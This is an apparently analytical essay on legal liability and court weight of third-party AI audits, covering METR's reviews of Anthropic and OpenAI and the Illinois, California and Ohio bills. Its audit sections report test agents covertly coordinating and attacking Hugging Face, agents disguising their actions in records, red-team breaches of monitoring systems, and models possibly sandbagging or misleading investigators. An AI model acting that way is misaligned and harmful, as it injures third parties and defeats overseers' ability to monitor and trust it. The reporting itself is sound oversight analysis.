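Letting injured people sue the certifier can help them recover more of their losses. PIP and Jensen Farms could not pay their victims in full, but their certifiers still had money or insurance. Certifiers that have to pay for their mistakes also have a reason to be strict, even if they lose clients as a result.

Certifiers reply that liability would force them to charge more. It probably would, but part of the increase would cover losses that victims now bear themselves. If careless audits led to one $50 million judgment for every 100 audits, certifiers would have to charge $500,000 more per audit to cover it. Legal fees would be an additional cost, especially if people also sued careful auditors.

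Defensive reporting is a more serious problem. An auditor that fears a lawsuit may examine fewer things, qualify every finding and avoid firm conclusions. The California court worried that standard-setters might similarly wait too long to adopt a new test, or refuse to revise an old standard because revising it would look like admitting it had been wrong. This matters for AI because testers keep discovering new ways for models to fail. A rule that made certifiers liable for careless inspections, but protected good-faith choices between disputed tests, would avoid some of these problems.

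Liability could also drive certifiers out of the market. The plumbing association in the *FNS* case predicted that it would have to stop inspecting pipes, but the court did not believe it. Underwriters' Laboratories, the blood-bank association and TÜV Rheinland all kept certifying after they lost in court. That is mildly reassuring, but these were large, established organizations, and the blood-bank award was small. Few firms have the staff and computing resources to audit a frontier model, so losing even one could leave developers with little choice of auditor.

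### Contracts, insurance and caps for AI auditors

An AI auditor can partly protect itself by describing its work precisely in its contract with the developer, because section 324A covers only what the auditor undertook to do. An auditor that agreed to examine the developer's security against hackers has not promised that the model gives safe medical advice.

A clause limiting damages to the audit fee is less useful, since it binds the developer but not a stranger such as Ms Ruiz. Similarly, in *Hanberry*, the magazine promised only a replacement or a refund with its seal, and the court held that this did not limit what an injured buyer could claim. The developer could instead promise to reimburse the auditor for any judgment, but that promise is valuable only if the developer can pay. PIP, for example, was in liquidation when the claims arrived.

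Insurance is the more dependable source of money, and the EU now requires notified bodies for medical devices to carry it. Insurers can also refuse to cover an auditor with poor methods. But they price risks from past claims, and there are almost none against AI auditors. Many claims may also come at once. If a hospital surveyor misses a shortage of nurses, the harm is mostly confined to one hospital, but if an AI auditor misses a flaw in a model, thousands of businesses may be using that model when the flaw is discovered.

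Suppose an auditor charges $2 million to examine a model. The auditor has $50 million of insurance and $10 million of its own money. It carelessly misses a flaw that injures patients in hundreds of hospitals, causing $3 billion in damages. If the auditor has to pay 10 percent, a third of the share the New Jersey jury gave the blood-bank association, it owes $300 million but can pay only $60 million.

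A statutory cap of $60 million would cost these patients nothing, because they could not have collected more. It might even help them if it persuaded an insurer to offer the cover. A cap equal to the audit fee would leave them $2 million to share and give the auditor little financial reason to be careful. The conduct a cap covers matters as well as its level. German law caps a financial auditor's liability to a listed company at 16 million euros for ordinary negligence, but removes the cap for gross negligence. A similar exception for AI auditors would keep the cap from protecting one that had skipped its tests.

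Even under a generous cap, the patients could not recover $2.94 billion of their losses from the auditor. They could try to recover that amount from the developer, unless the certificate gave the developer a defence. A legislature that capped the auditor's liability and also protected the certified developer would leave the patients with nearly all of the loss.

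## What does a frontier AI audit examine?

An AI auditor's liability depends partly on what it agreed to examine, and "audit" can refer to at least six kinds of work.

| What the outside body examines | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model's dangerous capabilities | The model failed at these tasks, with these tools | Whether it would succeed with better tools or more attempts |
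| Safeguards, such as filters and monitoring | These testers could not get past them in the time they had | Whether somebody else could |
| Security against theft and intrusion | The testers could not break in by the routes they tried | Other routes, and staff who already have access |
| The developer's own risk report | The evidence supports the developer's conclusion | Risks that the developer did not discuss |
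| The management system (ISO/IEC 42001) | The developer's policies and procedures meet the standard | Whether a particular model is safe |
| Compliance with the developer's published safety framework | The developer did what it promised | Whether it promised enough |

### Testing models and safeguards

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published many of the outside assessments of 2026. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 difficult software tasks, hoping to put a quick upper limit on its abilities, but the tasks were too easy to do so. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. The judgement was reasonable, but it relied on expert opinion as much as on test results.

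For Mythos 5.1, released to testers later in the year, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. A reader can conclude that competent outsiders found Anthropic's account plausible, but not that they produced most of the evidence.

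Tests of safeguards can be easier to interpret when an attack succeeds, because one success proves that a weakness exists, while failed attacks might only mean that the testers needed more time. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that a developer uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with other software). One was at Anthropic, and the other, with a colleague from the research group Redwood Research, was at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both.

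### Reviewing a risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues, with evidence, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In its February 2026 report, it concluded that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, would lead to one by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the report had not adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative.

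METR agreed with Anthropic because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. A developer's lawyer could truthfully tell a jury that an outside reviewer had endorsed the conclusion, and the claimant's lawyer could reply, just as truthfully, that the reviewer had found the report's evidence inadequate.

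METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published. METR saw some of this evidence through other projects but did not assess whether Anthropic should have left it out.

Some reviews cover much less. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

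### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had far more access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 employees. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models free. METR also received internal data, including training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, according to its own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

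METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Its estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

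Outsiders cannot check most of what an audit examines. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to publish a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

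Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

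METR used the private material to find a problem with Anthropic's August risk report that the public could not have found. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

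Anthropic had therefore understated the acceleration without quite saying anything false, though it did think its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. An auditor asked only to confirm that the public sentence was accurate might have passed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

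Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get "employee-like access". Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into those categories. The company has compared the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners report to a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR's main power is to publish its findings, subject to Anthropic's redactions.

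### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate with each other and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a Redwood researcher investigated the incident.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the planned two days. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its own investigation was sound. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems, and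 they could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

At first the investigators had about 285 records of what individual agents had done, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI searched more broadly, which brought the total to about 1,300. Many of the records were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR caught several errors in the model's analysis, expected there were others, and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

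METR also acknowledged that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, but a lawyer cross-examining the investigators would certainly use it to challenge their impartiality.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks that for a thorough investigation, investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, investigators got the interviews and most of the records, but they could not run the main model, and the effects of training were out of scope.

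METR can afford to refuse fees because donors support it. In August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. Unlike a hospital accreditor, it doesn't have to worry about losing a paying client, but it still needs the developer to give it access.

### A proposal for deeper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, sets a more ambitious target than any of these reviews. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors verify a developer's claims and also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They propose eight principles:

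- Cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.
- Examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.
- State how much assurance the audit gives.
- Give auditors secure access to confidential information, in proportion to the assurance they are supposed to provide.
- Keep findings up to date, and withdraw them automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.
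- Use expert auditors who disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.
- Let auditors choose their own methods and criteria, within a standard process.
- Publish clear reports on scope, reasoning and conclusions, with fuller versions for the company's board and sometimes for regulators.

An auditor's access could extend to a model's internal workings, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. METR saw some of this at Anthropic, but Anthropic withdrew access to information on the allocation of computing power.

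The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company. METR's access in its work at Anthropic seems close to AAL-2, but the work addressed one question instead of the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

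An auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at AAL-4. Every certificate available now therefore depends to some extent on the developer's honesty, just as TÜV's approval of the French breast implants depended on the manufacturer's. A statute that gave a certified developer a defence unless it had lied would rely on honesty that auditors cannot yet verify.

The proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This new body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more audits. But the proposal would also subject those organizations to much stricter scrutiny than they face now.

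### What Illinois will require

Illinois's SB 315, which Skadden dates to July 6, 2026, has narrower requirements. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, says large frontier developers must adopt a safety framework, publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

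The annual audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, describes them as audits of compliance with the act's framework requirements. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can impose security and confidentiality rules.

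Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, though the developer can presumably still pay the auditor, since it has to hire one. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report. According to a fact sheet from Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the developer must also publish a redacted report and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

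Illinois will probably get good evidence of whether developers keep their promises, but less evidence of whether those promises are adequate. Suppose a framework commits the developer to test every new model for its ability to help hackers. The developer could comply by running an easy test, while a competitor that promised a difficult test and skipped it once would fail the audit. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less, as hospitals do when they write internal policies.

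The requirement to use generally accepted standards will also be hard to apply, because the phrase comes from financial accounting and AI auditing has few comparable standards. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

### The limits that matter in court

An injury suit concerns a particular failure on a particular day, often in a product that has changed since the audit. METR published evaluations of three different Anthropic models between June 9 and September 22, 2026, so a yearly audit could miss an entire model. Safeguards change too. METR's criticisms of OpenAI's monitoring applied to the system as it was on or before July 21. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

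Even if the product has not changed, an auditor can test only a tiny fraction of its uses. Suppose the certifier of Ms Ruiz's prescription checker had tried 3,000 randomly chosen prescriptions and found no dangerous errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. The certifier could therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below about one in 1,000. At a million prescriptions a month, that could mean up to about 1,000 dangerous errors a month.

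Ruiz would learn even less from the result about patients like her. If 2 percent of the prescriptions were for people with weak kidneys, the certifier would have tested only 60 of them, and even if all 60 were correct, the error rate for these patients could still be about 5 percent. The certifier could test more prescriptions for kidney patients, but only if it had thought of this group.

The certifier would also have to test the whole product, including the software around the model. Solaiman pointed out that a weaker model with better software may outperform a stronger one. An excellent audit of the model inside the prescription checker might therefore provide little evidence about the checker itself.

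Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, or do badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes METR's check for this in OpenAI's GPT-5. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely, but it also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. Reviewing a model's records works less well if the records are unreliable. METR estimated that about 7 percent of the records it examined from the Hugging Face attack contained actions that agents had disguised as something else, though all the examples it found were small.

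Most of METR's work in 2026 concerned catastrophes, such as AI sabotaging its developer or accelerating research out of control. A favourable review of those risks is close to irrelevant when a chatbot gives a patient bad advice. Brundage and colleagues do list false medical information as a failure developers need to prevent, so a broader audit could be relevant to Ruiz's case. A certificate for the developer's management system would at most show that the developer had a procedure for finding such failures. Nobody seems to have studied whether developers with such certificates injure fewer people.

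### How it compares with a hospital survey

| | Hospital accreditation | Frontier AI audits in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | At least as strict as Medicare's published conditions | The developer's framework, or questions the two sides agree on |
| Timing | About every three years | No common cycle; yearly in Illinois from 2028 |
| Notice | None, in principle | The visit is arranged in advance |
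| Access | Wards, staff and patients' records | What the developer agrees to provide |
| Payment | The hospital pays | METR takes no fee; Illinois developers will hire their auditors |
| Publication | Surveys are usually confidential | METR publishes its findings, with redactions |
| Check on the inspector | Government observers and complaint investigations | No regular check |

The AI reviews are more open to the public, since anyone can read METR's criticisms of Anthropic, including its complaint about redactions. METR also has the advantage of refusing fees, though commercial auditors are unlikely to do the same.

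Hospital surveyors have a much firmer standard than AI auditors do. They may disagree about whether a ward has enough nurses, but they know that it must have enough, and they have decades of experience of what happens when it does not. AI auditors often have to decide what to measure first, and a model can become obsolete while they are deciding. Three years is a long time between hospital surveys, but a hospital usually changes less in that time than AI models do.

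Another serious gap is that nobody seems to have repeated one of METR's assessments at a developer. State teams reinspected accredited hospitals and showed how often the accreditors had missed major problems, but there is no comparable estimate of what METR misses. A second team would need much the same access as METR, and at present only the developer can grant it.

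## How did California settle the weight of an AI audit?

Nobody can yet estimate how often AI auditors miss serious problems, but California has already decided how much an audit should count in an injury suit. The legislature took almost eighteen months over it. The bill, SB 813, began in February 2025 as a proposal about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. In March its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text with a plan for private bodies to certify AI. CalMatters has kept every version, and the passage on injury suits changed repeatedly:

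| Date of text | Operative words | Effect in an injury suit |
|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | "an affirmative defense to liability" | A certificate defeats the claim |
| May 1, 2025 | "a rebuttable presumption that the developer exercised reasonable care" | A certificate helps the developer until the claimant produces contrary evidence |
| January 5, 2026 | None | Ordinary law applies |
| July 2, 2026 | "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" | An audit is evidence if it followed a standard "published" under the Act |
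| August 24, 2026 | The same | An audit is evidence if it followed a standard "identified" under the Act |

### Certification as a complete defence

Under the March 2025 text, the state's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs). Each applicant would have submitted a plan for auditing AI and dealing with problems that appeared later. The Attorney General could accept or refuse the plan but not modify it. Except in cases of intentional misconduct, a defendant could defeat an injury claim by proving that the AI "was certified by an MRO at the time of the plaintiff's injuries".

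SB 813's defence would have been unusually easy to prove. A company that invokes Ohio's data security law has to show that it followed its own security programme, but under SB 813 a certificate with the right date would have been enough. The defence would also have covered every defendant, not only the developer.

Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the bill, wanted to give companies a reason to volunteer for outside scrutiny. The bill's findings stated that "reducing litigation risk encourages investment and fosters innovation" and that private experts could update standards faster than a government agency. A group of academics and other AI specialists supported the bill for similar reasons. Fathom also had an interest in the outcome. It told legislators that it was one of only a handful of organizations likely to qualify as MROs.

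### Two examples that changed the bill

*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the April 29 hearing, called the defence "near total immunity". In its example, a company buys a certified AI application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the developer or the company, and the MRO would at worst lose its designation.

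In the committee's other example, a certified chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide. A separate bill then before the legislature would have let the family sue, but SB 813 would have blocked the suit.

The self-driving example is more damaging because the company knows about the danger. Putting the cars on the road might arguably be intentional misconduct, but the company did not intend to hurt anyone, and the committee thought intent would be extremely hard to prove. The defence would also have given such a company a reason not to investigate, because knowing less would make it safer in court.

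The committee also expected MROs to compete for clients by lowering their standards. The bill offered little protection against this, because each MRO would audit its own independence and report the result to the Attorney General. The committee suggested that developers might seek certification simply because customers and government buyers would trust them more.

Three advocacy groups gave a more dramatic example, in which a certified armed drone accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. They pointed out that the developer would keep its defence even if the Attorney General had already started to revoke the MRO's designation. The Consumer Attorneys of California thought courts could already give weight to good standards, and objected that injured people would lose their rights even if an MRO's standards were poor. That objection is hard to answer, because the bill gave a careless MRO's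 certificate the same force as a careful one's.

Industry groups opposed the bill too, although it would have protected many of their members. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were undefined and that the Attorney General's office lacked technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the state to use established bodies such as ISO and worried that MROs would exclude industry. In the letters the committee quoted, neither group objected to the defence itself.

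### The presumption comes and goes

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption, and the committee approved the bill by ten votes to none. The presumption protected only developers. A claimant could overcome it by "the introduction of admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption".

Under California's Evidence Code, some presumptions drop out of a case once the other side produces evidence that could support a contrary finding. This presumption reads much like those, so a claimant with a competent expert would have had little difficulty overcoming it.

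The Senate Appropriations Committee nevertheless worried about the cost to the courts, which it put at about $10,500 in staff time for each day of hearings. It reasoned that the presumption might encourage more people to sue, even though it favours defendants. The committee held the bill in May 2025, and the bill did not advance again that year.

In January 2026 McNerney removed the presumption. The new text created a state commission to designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which would still certify AI, but their certificates no longer had any stated effect in court. The Senate's floor analysis from that month quotes TechNet's complaint that the scheme now "lacks clear incentives". The complaint was reasonable, because outside scrutiny was voluntary for developers and the bill no longer offered the main legal reward for submitting to it. Fathom was still promoting the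 bill as "legal risk mitigation".

The sentence about evidence was added to the bill in July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists it among several amendments made in response to "stakeholder feedback", but doesn't say who asked for it. The Consumer Attorneys and the three advocacy groups were still on the Senate's list of opponents in January, after the presumption had been removed, so removing it may not have been enough to satisfy them. By July they were no longer on the Assembly committee's list.

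### Why the audits stayed voluntary

California had already tried to make audits compulsory. SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. An earlier version would also have required them to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they followed their safety protocols, with the results going to the Attorney General. Legislators dropped that requirement before the bill passed. They also removed audit requirements from a law on companion chatbots and from a bill on bias in medical AI.

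In a letter about another bill, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business associations had called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. The Assembly committee took this seriously and concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who could do them and what standards auditors should apply.

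That other bill, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, became the companion to SB 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the 2025 version set up a state enrollment process for AI auditors and minimum standards for audits required by state law. A version summarized by LegiList also limited auditors' employment ties with the companies they audited, restricted disclosure of confidential information and protected whistleblowers.

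Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. CIO Dive says the final AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 adds the IVO designation for auditors with special expertise in assessing AI risks. California is therefore developing the auditing profession before making audits compulsory, whereas Illinois has required audits without waiting for the profession to settle its standards.

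### What the Act requires

SB 813 puts the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's technology department, in charge of IVOs. Lawmakers removed the commission from the bill in late August, after the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the commission's ongoing costs would probably be tens of millions of dollars.

By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO. Applicants will have to show their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must also create procedures for suspending or ending a designation for poor work, false statements, conflicts of interest, missing records or lapses in cybersecurity. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

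An IVO must not be controlled by the company it assesses, or depend on that company for its operations or management. The August 24 text also ruled out financial dependence, but legislators removed that requirement two days later. An IVO may now accept payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. An IVO that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The Assembly's summary of the final bill nevertheless describes IVOs as "financially independent".

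Each IVO must report once a year to the agency and the legislature on its standards, its methods and any changes in its funding or governance. The Act does not require IVOs to publish their findings about particular AI systems.

The scheme is voluntary, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office stressed in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and nobody is liable "solely" for failing to meet a standard. The agency must state prominently on its website that it does not endorse any AI system.

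The Assembly passed the final bill by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 37 to none. Anthropic supported it, writing that independent evaluators could "check the homework" of AI developers. The last Senate analysis listed only one opponent, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose objections included one to the sentence about evidence.

### What section 8898.4(b) means

That sentence, section 8898.4(b) of the Government Code, applies to any suit alleging that a defendant's development, modification or use of AI caused harm. It makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant but not conclusive if the auditor followed a standard "identified under this chapter". The Act, reproduced in full on GovBuddy, does not explain the sentence further.

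In a negligence claim, a court would probably have done much the same without the Act, and Illinois treated accreditation standards similarly in *Darling*. The phrase "not conclusive" does prevent a developer from winning on the audit alone, and a claimant from winning just because an audit went badly. A court would also find it hard to create its own presumption after the legislature had considered one and dropped it.

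The sentence does not make every audit admissible. California courts generally admit relevant evidence, but a judge may exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value. A judge could still exclude an audit of a developer's data security in a case about a dangerous prescription. The Act covers only the fact that somebody performed an audit. A party that wants the jury to rely on the auditor's conclusions may still have to overcome a hearsay objection, usually by calling a witness. The Act neither makes the report privileged nor requires the developer to hand it over.

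The Act might change more in a product liability case, where evidence of careful procedures normally counts for little. Because section 8898.4(b) is not limited to negligence, a developer could argue that its audit is now relevant to "the action", whatever the claim. A judge could reasonably conclude that the legislature did not mean to change product liability law with a single word, and nothing in the committees' analyses suggests that it did.

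The Act also leaves unclear which audits qualify. As of July, the commission was supposed to publish its own standards, which anyone could have looked up. The final Act instead tells the agency to "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs. The agency must publish the criteria, but the Act does not clearly require it to list the standards. If it considers a standard and rejects it as too weak, it has arguably still "identified" it. The Business Software Alliance was right to complain that this term was undefined. The agency could solve much of the problem by publishing a list of the standards it accepts. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the sentence has nothing to apply to until the agency identifies some standards.

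At least on the wording of section 8898.4(b), the auditor does not have to be an IVO. The audit does not have to examine the product either, because in August legislators deleted the words "on the system or model" and redefined a "covered AI audit" as an examination of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Anthropic's letter similarly distinguished audits that assess internal controls from IVOs that can test the models themselves. A court might therefore decide that an IVO's technical test of a model is not an "audit". The test would probably reach the jury anyway under the ordinary rules, and in many injury cases it would be better evidence than a review of the company's procedures.

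### Bad audits and missing audits

An unfavourable audit should count as much as a favourable one. The Act requires that the auditor followed a standard, but not that the developer passed. Read literally, the Act would let a developer tell the jury it had commissioned an audit without mentioning that it had failed the audit. A judge should not allow that, because the jury cannot tell what the audit proves without knowing its result.

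A claimant can also use a bad audit result against the developer. The Act rules out liability based "solely" on failing to meet a standard, so the claimant would need other evidence that the developer was careless, such as expert testimony on why the failure mattered.

The Act does not mention developers that have never had an audit. The Business Software Alliance feared that voluntary audits would become "a de facto expectation", and it may be right. But even without SB 813, a claimant could have used the lack of an audit against a developer. The developer can now answer that the legislature deliberately let companies choose whether to be audited.

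### What a judge might tell the jury

California's standard jury instruction on custom is a reasonable model for instructing jurors about an audit. Under that instruction, jurors may consider customs and practices, but these do not necessarily determine what a reasonable person would have done. A judge could similarly tell jurors that they may consider what the auditor examined, when, and with what result, but that the audit alone does not prove the developer was careful or careless.

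The judge should be careful about mentioning the state's role. If an IVO performed the audit, the developer's lawyer can truthfully tell the jury that California designated this auditor for its "demonstrated expertise". Some jurors may conclude that California approved the system. The disclaimer on the agency's website will not help, because jurors are not supposed to look things up. The claimant should therefore ask the judge to tell jurors that the state has not endorsed the system.

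### One lawsuit under three versions

Suppose Ms Ruiz suffered kidney failure in California after the prescription checker approved a dangerous pair of drugs. A private body had approved the checker under a standard that did not require tests on kidney patients' records, though the body's confidential report recommended them. The pharmacist had twice seen the checker make the same mistake but kept using it. Ruiz sues the developer and the pharmacy for negligence, and the developer also for selling a defective product.

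Under the March 2025 text, both defendants defeat all her claims, including the product claim, by proving that the system was certified on the day she was injured, because the certificate was a defence to "liability" of any kind. She could try to show that the pharmacist's misconduct was intentional, but ignoring two errors looks careless or perhaps reckless, so her expert might never testify.

Under the May 2025 text, the pharmacy has no special protection, and the two earlier errors make the case against it strong. The developer is at first presumed to have used reasonable care. Ruiz's expert testifies that a careful developer would have run the missing tests, the judge finds that this contradicts the presumption, and the jury decides the negligence claim in the ordinary way. The presumption does not affect her product claim, because that claim does not depend on whether the developer was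 careful.

Under the Act as signed, Ruiz faces no presumption. If the agency has identified the standard, the developer can tell the jury about the audit. The pharmacy can too, because section 8898.4(b) also covers defendants that only use AI. Ruiz will want the audit report, because its recommendation about kidney patients shows that the developer had been warned, but the Act does not help her get it. Without the report, the jury may hear only that an outside auditor examined the system and approved it.

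Ruiz's position changed most in May 2025, when legislators gave up the complete defence. With a good expert, her case would go to the jury under either of the later versions. The presumption would have mattered most to a claimant who could not afford an expert, but such a claimant would probably have lost a negligence case this technical even without it.

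## What weight do other AI laws give certification?

California lets an AI audit count as evidence, while Illinois requires audits but gives them no role in injury suits. Other lawmakers have tried different combinations. The table shows where they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure and status | Who certifies | Compulsory? | Effect before a regulator | Effect in an injury suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
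| Ohio HB 628 (bill in committee) | IVOs licensed by the attorney general | No | None stated | Presumption against liability, hard to rebut |
| Texas AI law (in force) | Nobody | No | Part of a defence against penalties | None stated |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law (replaced) | Nobody | No certificate required | Presumption of reasonable care | None stated |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Federally licensed IVOs | Yes, for large developers | Audit reports go to a federal agency | No defence for developers, but immunity for IVOs |
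| White House Accord (signed) | An auditor the company chooses | No | None | Possibly evidence of custom |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (main duties postponed) | The maker or a notified body | Yes | Presumption of conformity if the maker uses listed standards | Evidence, but no defence |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (in use) | Nobody | No | One way to demonstrate compliance | None stated |

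### Ohio's presumption against liability

Ohio's bill would give a certificate more weight in court than anything else in the table. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, the attorney general would license IVOs to verify that AI systems keep particular risks at an acceptable level. Each licence would list the risks the IVO could verify and, where relevant, the part of the market it could work in. Developers would not have to use an IVO.

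A defendant would get a "rebuttable presumption against liability" if an IVO had verified the system and the verification was still valid when the injury happened. The injury would also have to arise from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and did verify. California's first draft had no such limit.

To rebut the presumption, the claimant would need clear and convincing evidence that the defendant did at least one of these things, and that it caused the injury:

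- It acted intentionally, wilfully or recklessly.
- It misled the IVO to get the verification.
- It broke a promise to the IVO or a condition of the verification.
- It kept a new risk, or other information it had to report, from the IVO.
- It ignored a correction that the IVO had ordered.

The list does not include ordinary carelessness or a poor inspection. A claimant could prove that the developer was careless and that the IVO had hardly tested the system, and still lose, so the protection is stronger than the word "presumption" suggests. The bill also covers any claim for personal injury or property damage, so it would apply to product liability as well as negligence.

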